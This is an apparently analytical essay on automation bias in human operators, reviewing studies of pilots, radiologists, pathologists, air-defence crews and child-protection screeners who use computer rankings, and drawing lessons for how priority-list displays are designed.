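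Both routes were reasonable, so nobody had yet made a mistake. The researchers had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they did not foresee it in this case. A designer who knows about automation bias in general can still miss it in a particular display, so it helps to test the display on many different cases.

The second case showed a benefit of the suggestions. A flight from Oakland to Joliet could pass north or south of a storm. The computer suggested going north, which was the shortest route within the limits on turbulence and precipitation. The southern route had headwinds, but the smaller storm cell on that side made it look attractive. Four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south, using about 3% more fuel and taking about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map.

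The researchers chose the third case because the computer's suggestion was bad. Storms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio. With limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow together. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation, it proposed a better route to the west. The limits that sounded most cautious thus produced the more dangerous route, and pilots using the third version of the tool saw that route first. The designer of a priority list makes a similar choice when setting a threshold or a default sort order.

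Four of those ten pilots took the eastern route, although nine of the ten had worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who drew their own routes and three of those who could ask for one. Several made a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third and rejected it for that reason alone. They found no other alternative and went back to the computer's route without asking what would happen if the storms beside it grew. One of them told the researchers afterwards that he preferred the western route.

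An operator can thus consider alternatives and still favour the computer's answer if they reject each alternative for a single flaw but don't look for flaws in that answer. A surveyor might dismiss a low-ranked square because one resident reports seeing no mines there, then accept the top-ranked square without asking anyone.

The numbers in this case are weak evidence by themselves. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for the difference between four pilots and one. If the tool made no difference and five of these 20 pilots would have chosen badly anyway, chance would put at least four of the five in the automatic group about 15% of the time. The first case is stronger statistical evidence that suggestions change what pilots choose, and the pilots' spoken reasoning helps explain how.

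Drawing a route by hand did not guarantee a good one either. One pilot, with no suggestion from the computer, chose each next point to avoid the nearest storm and ended up with the poor eastern route. Another went all the way around the storms to the east, using 24% more fuel than the western route. Making operators do more of the work themselves can prevent some errors, but it brings back the errors the tool was meant to prevent.

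In the fourth case, a single storm near Dallas left only a few sensible routes, and the tool made no clear difference. A third of the pilots went south to be surer of avoiding the storm, which used about 2% more fuel and added three minutes. The others mostly preferred the shorter route. Some disagreements with a computer's ranking similarly come from differences over how much safety is worth, and a test that counts every choice other than the top-ranked option as an error will misjudge them.

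Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because it doesn't show a designer what to change. They suggest the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn when a route passes close to a developing storm. They did not test either idea, and they caution that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one.

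### AI advice in air traffic control

The aids in these studies were simple compared with the AI systems of 2026, and they failed in ways that the researchers had planned or understood in advance. Even the developers of a model trained on data may not know where it will go wrong. That could make operators more cautious or leave them with no idea what to check.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, studied how controllers respond when a system explains its advice. The system proposes new flight paths when aircraft are about to come too close together. It generates many combinations of paths, then repeatedly varies and recombines them, favouring those with shorter conflicts, shorter flights and fewer changes of direction. The participants were 11 experienced controllers, most of them now instructors, and 10 trainees about to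 start at a control centre. The researchers compared advice alone with advice accompanied by a heat map, a coloured picture meant to explain the advice.

Recordings of brain activity indicated that the heat map reduced mental workload for both experts and trainees, and both groups were more willing to use the system when they had it. Neither measure can show how the heat map affected automation bias. Workload may have fallen because the controllers understood the advice sooner, or because the heat map reassured them enough that they stopped checking the advice.

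To find out, researchers would have to record what controllers do when the advice is wrong. Simulators are well suited to this. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested whether 20 airline pilots noticed a gradual engine failure or ice build-up sooner when flying by hand than with automation. A trial of AI advice could include deliberate errors, such as a proposed path that leads to a new conflict, and count how many controllers accept them with and without the heat map.

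## Evidence from medicine, air defence and child protection

Radiology researchers have already run trials of this kind with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs the researchers know about in advance. Mammography suits these trials because readers sort many similar images into a few standard categories, and biopsies or later scans show whether a classification was correct.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

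Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Next to each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system, but no such system existed. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

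| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. When the AI's suggestions were right, all three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell which radiologists would catch an error.

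The gap between the two columns combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so it does not measure harm alone. Some radiologists would also have chosen a wrong category without any suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

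The fake system was wrong on 30% of the 40 test cases, far more often than a hospital would probably accept. At that error rate, the table implies overall accuracy of 62% for inexperienced radiologists and 71% for very experienced ones. If the system were wrong only 5% of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, the figures would be 77% and 80%. A more accurate system would hide most of the difference between the groups, and radiologists might rely on it more.

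In a separate study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### Cancers that a commercial system missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied the bias using a commercial AI product and its real mistakes. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the software, which marked any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had chosen the mammograms to include 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 normal mammograms on which it raised a false alarm.

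The median reader caught 71% of the 14 cancers without the software and 39% with it. Because the same people read the same images both times, this comparison measures harm more directly than the earlier experiment did. Everyone did the unaided reading first, so boredom or haste in the second round could have lowered the result. But *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' eye movements changed only on images where the software was wrong, which general tiredness would not explain.

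On the missed cancers, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times per second with the software and 0.47 times without it. Taib and colleagues take this as a sign that readers searched less. But the change is much smaller than the drop in cancers found, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

Surprisingly, readers correctly passed more of those 14 normal mammograms when the software falsely marked something suspicious on them (39%) than when they worked alone (21%). Hall concludes that radiologists are sensibly sceptical of AI alarms. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests another explanation. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on one normal mammogram when they read it alone. When the software marked three areas on the same case, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out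 of 100, only two readers still marked anything. The low scores may have reassured readers who would otherwise have been suspicious. If so, they were relying on the software here too, and it helped them.

The test set held far more AI errors than ordinary screening would, and the readers had little experience working with AI, so these effects could be much larger or smaller in a clinic. Marking more areas to miss fewer cancers would also take readers more time. They spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

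### Tumour estimates with and without a time limit

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to give a reliable result. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI estimates came from a working model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and far off on the rest.

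The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or 7%, a participant who had been right alone followed the model to the wrong side. In another 29, a participant corrected a mistake by following the model. Although these switches caused more mistakes than they corrected, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

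Both results make sense if people partly average the two figures. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as

F = (1 − w)I + wA

where I is the person's own first estimate, A is the AI's figure and w is the weight that the person gives the AI. When they fitted a similar model to the data, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the person's own estimate 0.55. A pathologist who thinks 18% of the cells are tumour cells and then sees an AI estimate of 40% would therefore end up at about 28%. Averaging two imperfect estimates is usually a good way to reduce error, and nobody in this example has blindly accepted the AI's answer. But if the true figure is 20%, the pathologist has moved from the right side of the line to the wrong one. The threshold on a priority list is a line of the same kind.

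The 7% figure is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the model was right and could not mislead anyone, so the chance that a wrong suggestion overturns a correct judgement must be higher. But people's estimates vary from day to day, so some of the 38 correct judgements that became wrong might have done so without any AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

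There were 19 of these reversals with the time limit and 19 without it. Their average error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, but errors varied so much that chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five. The full set of estimates gives better evidence. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), average reliance rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a ten-second countdown is an odd form of pressure, because pathologists usually feel rushed by the number of cases waiting for them.

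### How reordering a worklist delays what the AI misses

An AI system that reorders a radiology worklist can harm patients even if it never misleads a radiologist. When it moves some patients' scans forward, other patients wait longer, including those whose disease it missed. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 87 triage devices of this kind.

Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modelled these queues at the FDA. Their formulas become simple for a single radiologist who finishes each scan before starting the next and takes equally long, on average, over every kind of scan. Let S be the average reading time, ρ the share of the radiologist's time that reading takes up, and ρ₊ the share that flagged scans take up. The average waits are then

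without AI: W = ρS / (1 − ρ)

flagged scans: W₊ = ρS / (1 − ρ₊)

unflagged scans: W₋ = W / (1 − ρ₊)

Suppose a scan takes 30 minutes to read, reading fills 80% of the radiologist's time, and an AI device flags a fifth of all scans. Without the device, the average wait is 120 minutes. With it, flagged scans wait an average of 29 minutes and unflagged ones 143. A patient whose brain bleed the device misses therefore waits, on average, 23 minutes longer than without AI, and almost two hours longer than if the device had flagged the scan. The overall average is still 120 minutes, because changing the order does not give the radiologist more time.

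The hospital could lower the device's threshold so that it missed fewer bleeds. But if the device then flagged half of all scans, those scans would wait 40 minutes, and scans with bleeds it still missed would wait 200 minutes.

Patients with an urgent condition that no device is designed to detect also wait longer. In one of the FDA simulations, a device flagged blocked arteries in the brain, but none flagged subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull. At the setting that saved the most time for patients with a blocked artery, patients with this bleed waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without AI. As the device raised more false alarms, the delay grew to about 50 minutes. Adding a second device for subdural haemorrhage removed the delay, but patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, another dangerous bleed that neither device flagged, still waited longer. A hospital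 that measured waits only for the conditions its devices target would miss these delays.

Averages also don't show the worst cases. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays using data from a university hospital in Hamburg. The AI looked for eight findings and put pneumothorax (collapsed lung) at the top of the list.

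| Order of the worklist | Average time to report a pneumothorax | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 80.1 min | 890 min |
| AI that missed 18% of pneumothoraxes | 35.6 min | 1,178 min |
| AI that missed 5% but raised more false alarms | 36.7 min | 1,293 min |
| AI that missed 18%, with a limit on waiting | 38.5 min | 979 min |
| AI that made no errors | 30.3 min | 320 min |

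The AI cut the average time by more than half, but the longest time rose from about 15 hours to almost 20. X-rays on which the AI found nothing went to the back of the list with the normal ones, whose average time rose from 80 to 114 minutes. Reducing the misses to 5% did not shorten the longest time, perhaps because the few X-rays the AI still missed were now behind many more false alarms. The longest time is a single case out of tens of thousands, so small differences between the rows mean little.

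The limit on waiting moved any X-ray to the front of the queue once it had waited too long. This undid most of the increase in the longest wait and added only three minutes to the average wait. The limit is an attractive safeguard because it works even if nobody notices the AI's mistake.

These simulations covered only the time to a report. In practice, a patient whose disease the AI missed could wait longer and then get a less careful reading.

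Results from real hospitals are mixed. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which systems that reordered the list cut turnaround times by 43.7%, while those that only displayed a notification cut them by 7.6%. But at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, researchers evaluated a commercial tool for brain bleeds on nearly 10,000 head scans and found that radiologists detected bleeds less accurately with it and took longer on average to report them, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*.

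AI did not seem to delay any group of patients at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, and then again at least four weeks later in an order set by AI. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 711 to 42 minutes for critical X-rays and from 826 to 88 minutes for normal ones. Reordering alone could not explain these reductions, but the AI also helped write the reports, and the median time a radiologist spent on a normal X-ray fell from two minutes to 12 seconds.

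Sridharan and colleagues measured speed but did not test whether the faster reports were as accurate. Radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases, so they were not accepting everything, but they added a finding of their own in only 3.1%. These figures could mean that the AI reports too much and misses very little, or that radiologists checked what it had marked and paid little attention to the rest of the image.

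### Patriot and Aegis

Air defence crews also work from priority lists, often with much less time. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar. Each has a mode in which the system identifies and ranks threats and a person decides whether to fire, and another in which it fires by itself unless someone stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services used these similar systems.

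During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot air defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. In the other two, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, a crew member confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target, which is a commission error.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found a chain of human and technical failures. It concluded that the displays, software and operating rules did not suit the mission. Army guidance from 2002 had made the automatic mode the default. That is understandable for defence against ballistic missiles, which leave a crew very little time to decide, but it is riskier when friendly aircraft are in the air. Critics also said the training drilled crews in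 fixed routines and gave them little practice in judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust the system. From all this, crews learned to react quickly and not to question it.

The Navy, by contrast, gives sailors a job besides approving what the system proposes. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment that checks whether an aircraft is friendly may be faulty, and advises sending other aircraft to take a look.

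This emphasis on human judgement has not prevented disaster either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

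The Vincennes crew seem to have misread what Aegis showed because they expected an attack. Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as a case of bias against automation, but it is not obvious that the crew distrusted the system. Their error resembles that of the pilots in NASA's simulator who remembered signs of a fire that were never there, although the pilots' false expectation came from the automation rather than the situation. Making the crew more sceptical of Aegis would not have helped them take in the correct information it displayed.

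The comparison can't establish which service had the safer approach, because the two systems faced different threats, there were only a handful of accidents, and Kahn and colleagues don't report how often crews rightly refused to fire. The Navy manual also dates from after the Vincennes shootdown, so it isn't evidence of how that crew had trained. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that requiring a person to approve each attack is a weak safeguard if training and default settings both push towards approval.

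### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The child protection hotline in Allegheny County provides the best evidence that operators do not always follow a wrong score. Since 2016, its call screeners have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from county records. They need a supervisor's approval to leave a case with one of the highest scores uninvestigated.

For a time after the launch, a technical fault miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later compared these scores with the ones the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they report that screeners were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

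De-Arteaga and colleagues first showed that screeners' decisions changed after the tool arrived, so the screeners were using it. This matters because screeners who ignored the tool would also have seemed good at rejecting wrong scores. If they judged each call on its merits, their decisions would still match correct scores more often than incorrect ones. The screeners in the study seem to have given the score some weight and departed from it when it did not fit the rest of what they knew.

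Screeners had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, and the model did not use that description. They could also look up the family's history in the county's records, so they could still find the correct information if the fault had caused the model to miscount something in that history. A low score for a family with a long and worrying record would have looked odd.

This is strong evidence that people do not defer to every number a computer gives them. The screeners were doing their normal jobs, with real children at risk, and no researcher had warned them to expect errors. It is weaker evidence that screeners could be relied on to catch mistakes, because they still followed some of the wrong scores, and overriding a score was not necessarily the right decision for the child. The tool was also new, so staff had not yet had years of mostly sensible scores to make them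 complacent.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

These cases differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a single cause. But some of the differences recur and help a designer guess where automation bias will be worst.

One factor is how easy it is to check the system. A mammogram reader can check a spot that the software marks, but when it marks nothing, the reader has to search the whole image, which is the work the software was supposed to reduce. This may partly explain why missed cancers did so much more damage than false alarms in the British study. The pathologists could have checked the AI's figure properly only by counting cells, which takes too long for routine work, so partly averaging the two estimates was a reasonable compromise. However, people sometimes skip even easy checks, as the students in Skitka's experiments often did when they only had to glance at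 a gauge.

Independent information seems to matter even more. The call screeners had a source of information that the model did not have. A radiologist looks at the same image that the AI analysed, so may have no other information to check a wrong suggestion against. A survey team that interviews residents about landmines is more like the call screeners, provided that it does the interviews before deciding which squares to skip.

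Experience helps more against false alarms than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI, and some of the AI's findings were false. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false findings as clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The groups were small, but the result fits the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. However, the readers in the British study had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many more cancers when the software gave no prompt. Skilled readers can tell that a bulge in an artery is harmless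 once they look at it, but their skill is less useful for parts of a scan they do not examine.

Operators' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are checking the AI's output. Pathology staff who were confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. Their average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale with the AI. A supervisor who asks operators whether they are sure of a decision may therefore get the most confident answers from those who relied on the AI.

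Finally, operators need the authority to override the system and practice in using it. The screeners in Allegheny County had to ask a supervisor before setting aside the highest scores, and they did so. Patriot crews in the mode that required human approval could also refuse to fire, but their training had given them little practice in deciding when to refuse.

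## Choosing what the screen shows and when

A display's designer decides what operators see and when they see it, and both affect how many wrong rankings the operators catch. The designer usually has little say over how experienced the operators are or whether they may override the system.

### Showing the situation or recommending an action

Ice on the wings or on the tailplane, the small wing at the back, can make an aircraft stall, and the two kinds of stall call for nearly opposite responses. The pilot generally lowers the nose and adds power in a wing stall, but doing the same in a tailplane stall can make it worse. A status display shows the pilot where the ice is, while a command display recommends a response.

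*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested a status display and a command display with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches, 16 of them with ice. Nine pilots used each display and nine had no aid. The displays were right 70% of the time. Correct information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, both groups did worse than the pilots without an aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

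A likely reason is that a status display leaves the pilot to choose the response. A pilot warned of tailplane ice may notice, while choosing, that the aircraft is not handling as it would with an iced tail. To check the advice on a command display, the pilot has to work backwards from the recommended action to the kind of ice it implies. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

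Few organisations would install an aid that is wrong 30% of the time, so it matters whether the difference persists as aids improve. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people decided which friendly unit should attack which enemy. An aid either supplied relevant information or recommended attacks, and it was right 60% or 80% of the time. When the 80% aid was wrong, recommendations reduced accuracy more than information did. When the 60% aid was wrong, both formats reduced accuracy. The choice of format therefore mattered more with the better aid, perhaps because people had more reason to accept its recommendations without checking.

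A priority list can describe a situation, like a map that colours each square by its risk of mines, or recommend an action, like a plan that names the squares to survey this month. A queue's designer may intend the order only to describe urgency, but operators take cases from the top, so in practice the queue works as a recommendation. A designer who wants surveyors to think about the risk could show them the map and let them draw up the plan, with the computer adding up the cost.

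Recommendations and status displays also fail differently. When a recommendation is wrong, operators tend to carry out the wrong action quickly, and the recorded rate of agreement with the system is high. A status display leads to slower decisions, and operators can still draw the wrong conclusion from correct information, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did. Recommending an action makes sense when a delay is about as dangerous as a mistake and the operator has no time to work out what is wrong. This is the case when an aircraft is already stalling, but mine surveys have no emergencies of this kind.

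### How much of the list to show

The command-and-control experiment tested three forms of recommendation: a ranking of all possible attacks, the top three, or only the best one. When the 80% reliable aid was wrong, all three reduced accuracy more than plain information did. Showing more options did not prevent this loss of accuracy, although a difference between the forms could easily go undetected with only 18 people.

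Every length of list hides something, and the resulting errors are likely to look different.

| What the screen shows | What it hides | How failure is likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| One top item | The alternatives, and how close they came | Operators accept the item without comparing it with anything |
| A short list | Cases just below the cut-off, and assumptions that the listed items share | Operators choose carefully among options that are all wrong |
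| Unordered groups | Differences within a group | Operators invent an order, such as nearest first |
| The whole ranking | Nothing in principle, but few operators reach the bottom | Checking stops at about the same rank every day |

It is easy to overlook an assumption shared by every item on a short list. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered four replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. On a quarter of the questions, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so all four options replaced the wrong ingredient. Comparing them, however carefully, could not lead participants to the right answer. A surveyor would have the same problem if the top five squares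 all ranked high because someone had entered one mine incident at the wrong coordinates.

A designer can reduce this risk by choosing options that differ in more than their scores. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that does this for congestion on the power grid, where some lines or other equipment are due to carry more electricity than they safely can. The tool searches for remedies that are good and different from one another, then shows evidence for and against each. Layton and colleagues similarly suggested showing pilots the best route on each side of a storm.

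Comparing options takes time, which grid operators do not always have. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) draws on two sessions in which operators thought aloud in the control room of TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time but uncertain weather forecasts. Closer to real time, the forecasts improve but operators have less time to decide. The researchers therefore propose a different list length for each stage. For the next day, the operator would get families of plans to suit different forecasts, and for later the same day, a set of plans with different costs and risks. In an emergency, the tool would help the operator settle on a single plan.

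Even in the emergency version, the operator acts before the computer, by naming the region to work on and setting a time limit of, say, five minutes. This narrows the search and gives the operator a chance to form a view of the problem. The proposal seems sensible, but it relies on the operator identifying the problem correctly under pressure. If the operator names the wrong region, a tool that searches only that region will not correct the mistake.

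The cut-off at the end of a short list has its own effect. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists each looked for 33 possible findings on 40 animal X-rays. An AI system gave a confidence figure for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or above. Some radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, while others had to judge each X-ray before seeing it.

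Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of the findings with confidence between 60% and 65%, but only 20% of those between 55% and 59%. For radiologists who judged first, the figures were 40% and 25%. Some of the gap therefore comes from the findings themselves, because those above the line were easier to see or more often present. But the gap was almost twice as large when the triangles were visible from the start. The radiologists could see from the confidence figures that findings on either side of the line were nearly the same, yet they seem to have paid less attention to those without a triangle. A priority list that stops at the twentieth case may likewise lead operators to neglect the twenty-first, and letter bands create several such lines. Showing a few cases from just below the cut-off would at least remind operators that the list continues.

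### What a simpler display can leave out

Simplifying a priority list saves the operator time and makes the important facts easier to find. RELand, for example, uses 70 features, and a surveyor would take too long to read all 70 values for each of forty squares. But a designer who simplifies the screen may remove evidence that the ranking is wrong along with the irrelevant detail. The operator can't tell when this has happened, because the screen doesn't show that anything is missing.

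One way to choose what the screen shows is to include a fact only if knowing it might reasonably lead an operator to do something different. This test rules out decorative graphics, repeated figures and the third decimal place of a risk score. The screen does have to show a farmer's report of an explosion in a low-scoring square, and the date of the data if fighting has moved since. It should also distinguish squares that scored low because surveyors found them safe from those that scored low because nobody has ever been there.

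Designers should be more reluctant than they usually are to cut labels and units to save space. On the Airbus that crashed near Strasbourg, a steep descent and a gentle one looked much alike on the cockpit display. Spelling out the unit would have taken a little more space and made it easier to notice that the two had been confused.

Default answers can also make it unclear whether anyone has made a decision. In the X-ray study, each finding started with the answer "No" and a likelihood of 0%. About three quarters of the likelihoods were still at 0% when the radiologists finished. Fogliato and colleagues could not tell whether a radiologist had ruled a finding out or had not bothered to change the default. Leaving the answers blank would have solved this, but each radiologist would have had to make at least 1,320 entries for the 40 X-rays, most of them to record that a finding was absent.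 A reasonable compromise would be to require an explicit answer only for the few findings that would be dangerous to miss.

When operators are busy, designers have to cut more from the screen, and evidence that contradicts the ranking is more useful to keep than evidence that supports it, even though supporting evidence makes the screen look coherent. An operator who is going to follow the ranking anyway gains little from more reasons to do so, but one good reason against it could prevent an error. However, almost every case has some contradicting evidence, and a warning on every row would be as useless as the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment. Designers therefore have to set a standard for what counts as a contradiction and accept that it will exclude some real ones.

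If a display leaves out too much, errors tend to cluster in cases where the decisive fact was in a different system. Operators may also start keeping their own notes or phoning colleagues for information that used to be on the screen. Managers can use these habits to identify what to put back, though they sometimes treat them as resistance to the new tool.

### Layers of detail

A layered display shows a summary first and more detail on request, so that designers need not choose between the two. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* (2025) applies this idea to six uses of AI in aviation. Construal level theory, which comes from psychology, holds that people think in general terms about things that are far away in time, space or social distance, and in detail about things that are near. The paper uses these levels to divide information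 between the summary and the layers beneath it.

The method's worked example is an assistant for air traffic controllers at airports with a single runway. It suggests an order for arriving and departing aircraft and updates it as conditions change. A short text explains every change, and controllers can select parts of the screen to open further levels of explanation. The method covers what to show, when, for how long and in how much detail, but leaves the visual design to the designer.

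This suits a controller who has only a few seconds to look at the screen, but it depends on the controller having a reason to look further. The pilots who accepted the computer's route on a map of the whole country could have zoomed in and seen how close it passed to a storm, but nothing looked wrong at that scale. The summary therefore has to show that a contradiction exists, even if the details are one level down. For a low-scoring map square, a short note that one resident's report conflicts with the score would give a surveyor a reason to open the file.

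More detail about how the AI reached its answer can also mislead. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a display that broke a task into steps and showed the AI's intermediate answers. It reports that the display could help on difficult tasks where the AI's advice was misleading. People also became less confident after checking the advice, which may reflect a more critical attitude. But when people got no feedback on their performance, a misleading intermediate answer could leave them unsure how accurate the AI was. The researchers think this uncertainty may have led them to rely on the AI more.

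GridOptions, one of the first AI-based tools used in the control room of a high-voltage grid, presents its information in layers. The operator starts with an overview table of how the grid would run without changes, finds the hours with congestion, and opens a detailed table to see which equipment is overloaded and by how much. The operator then adds the tool's proposed strategies to the overview, picks a promising one, and checks it in the detailed table. A final layer shows a drawing of the substation with the exact switches to change.

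Viebahn and colleagues evaluated the tool with all eight senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but everyone finished. Three of the eight then used the tool freely on some larger tasks. They rated its usability at 92 out of 100 and their workload at zero. They went through the screens almost exactly as the designers had expected, but sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches to change.

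Studies rarely include every user of a tool, and the results are encouraging for a control room whose operators had little experience with AI. However, the researchers had picked two of the three operators for the larger tasks because they had done so well on the small ones, and none of the test cases included a poor suggestion from the AI. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing poor suggestions next. They expect that showing several options, with evidence for and against each, reduces over-reliance, which is reasonable but untested. Skipping the drawings could lead to errors, because an operator who assumes that the switching is routine will not notice when it isn't.

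Testing operators with poor suggestions requires a way to score their decisions, which is harder for a power grid than for a mammogram because a grid problem can have several good solutions. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to score operators who use ACAT, a tool that recommends how to prepare for the loss of any single piece of grid equipment. The researchers measure how long an operator takes, how many changes the operator makes to the grid, and how far the grid ends up outside its operating limits. They score a decision by these measures whether or not the tool recommended it. The method offers a way to measure automation bias in a control room, but the researchers had tried it on only one participant, so the paper gives no estimate of how common the bias is.

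### Before or after the operator's own judgement

The designs described so far show the ranking from the moment the operator starts work. A designer can also hold it back until the operator has made a judgement or asks for it.

In the experiment with photographs of meals, Buçinca and colleagues tried three ways of making people think before they accepted the AI's advice. In one, participants gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the suggestions. In another, they saw the suggestions only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestions to appear. The researchers compared these designs with displays that showed the suggestions at once, and with having no AI at all. The results cover 199 people recruited online.

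| | No AI | Suggestions at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Identified the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who had to think first were more than three times as likely to find the right ingredient as those who saw the suggestions at once, though they still did much worse than people without any AI. Their overall results were no better than those of people who saw the suggestions at once, because they did worse when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of questions, and the averages imply that correct answers on the rest fell from about 72% to about 67%. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on which mistakes matter more. A hospital, for example, might accept a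 few more ordinary errors to catch more of the cancers its software had missed.

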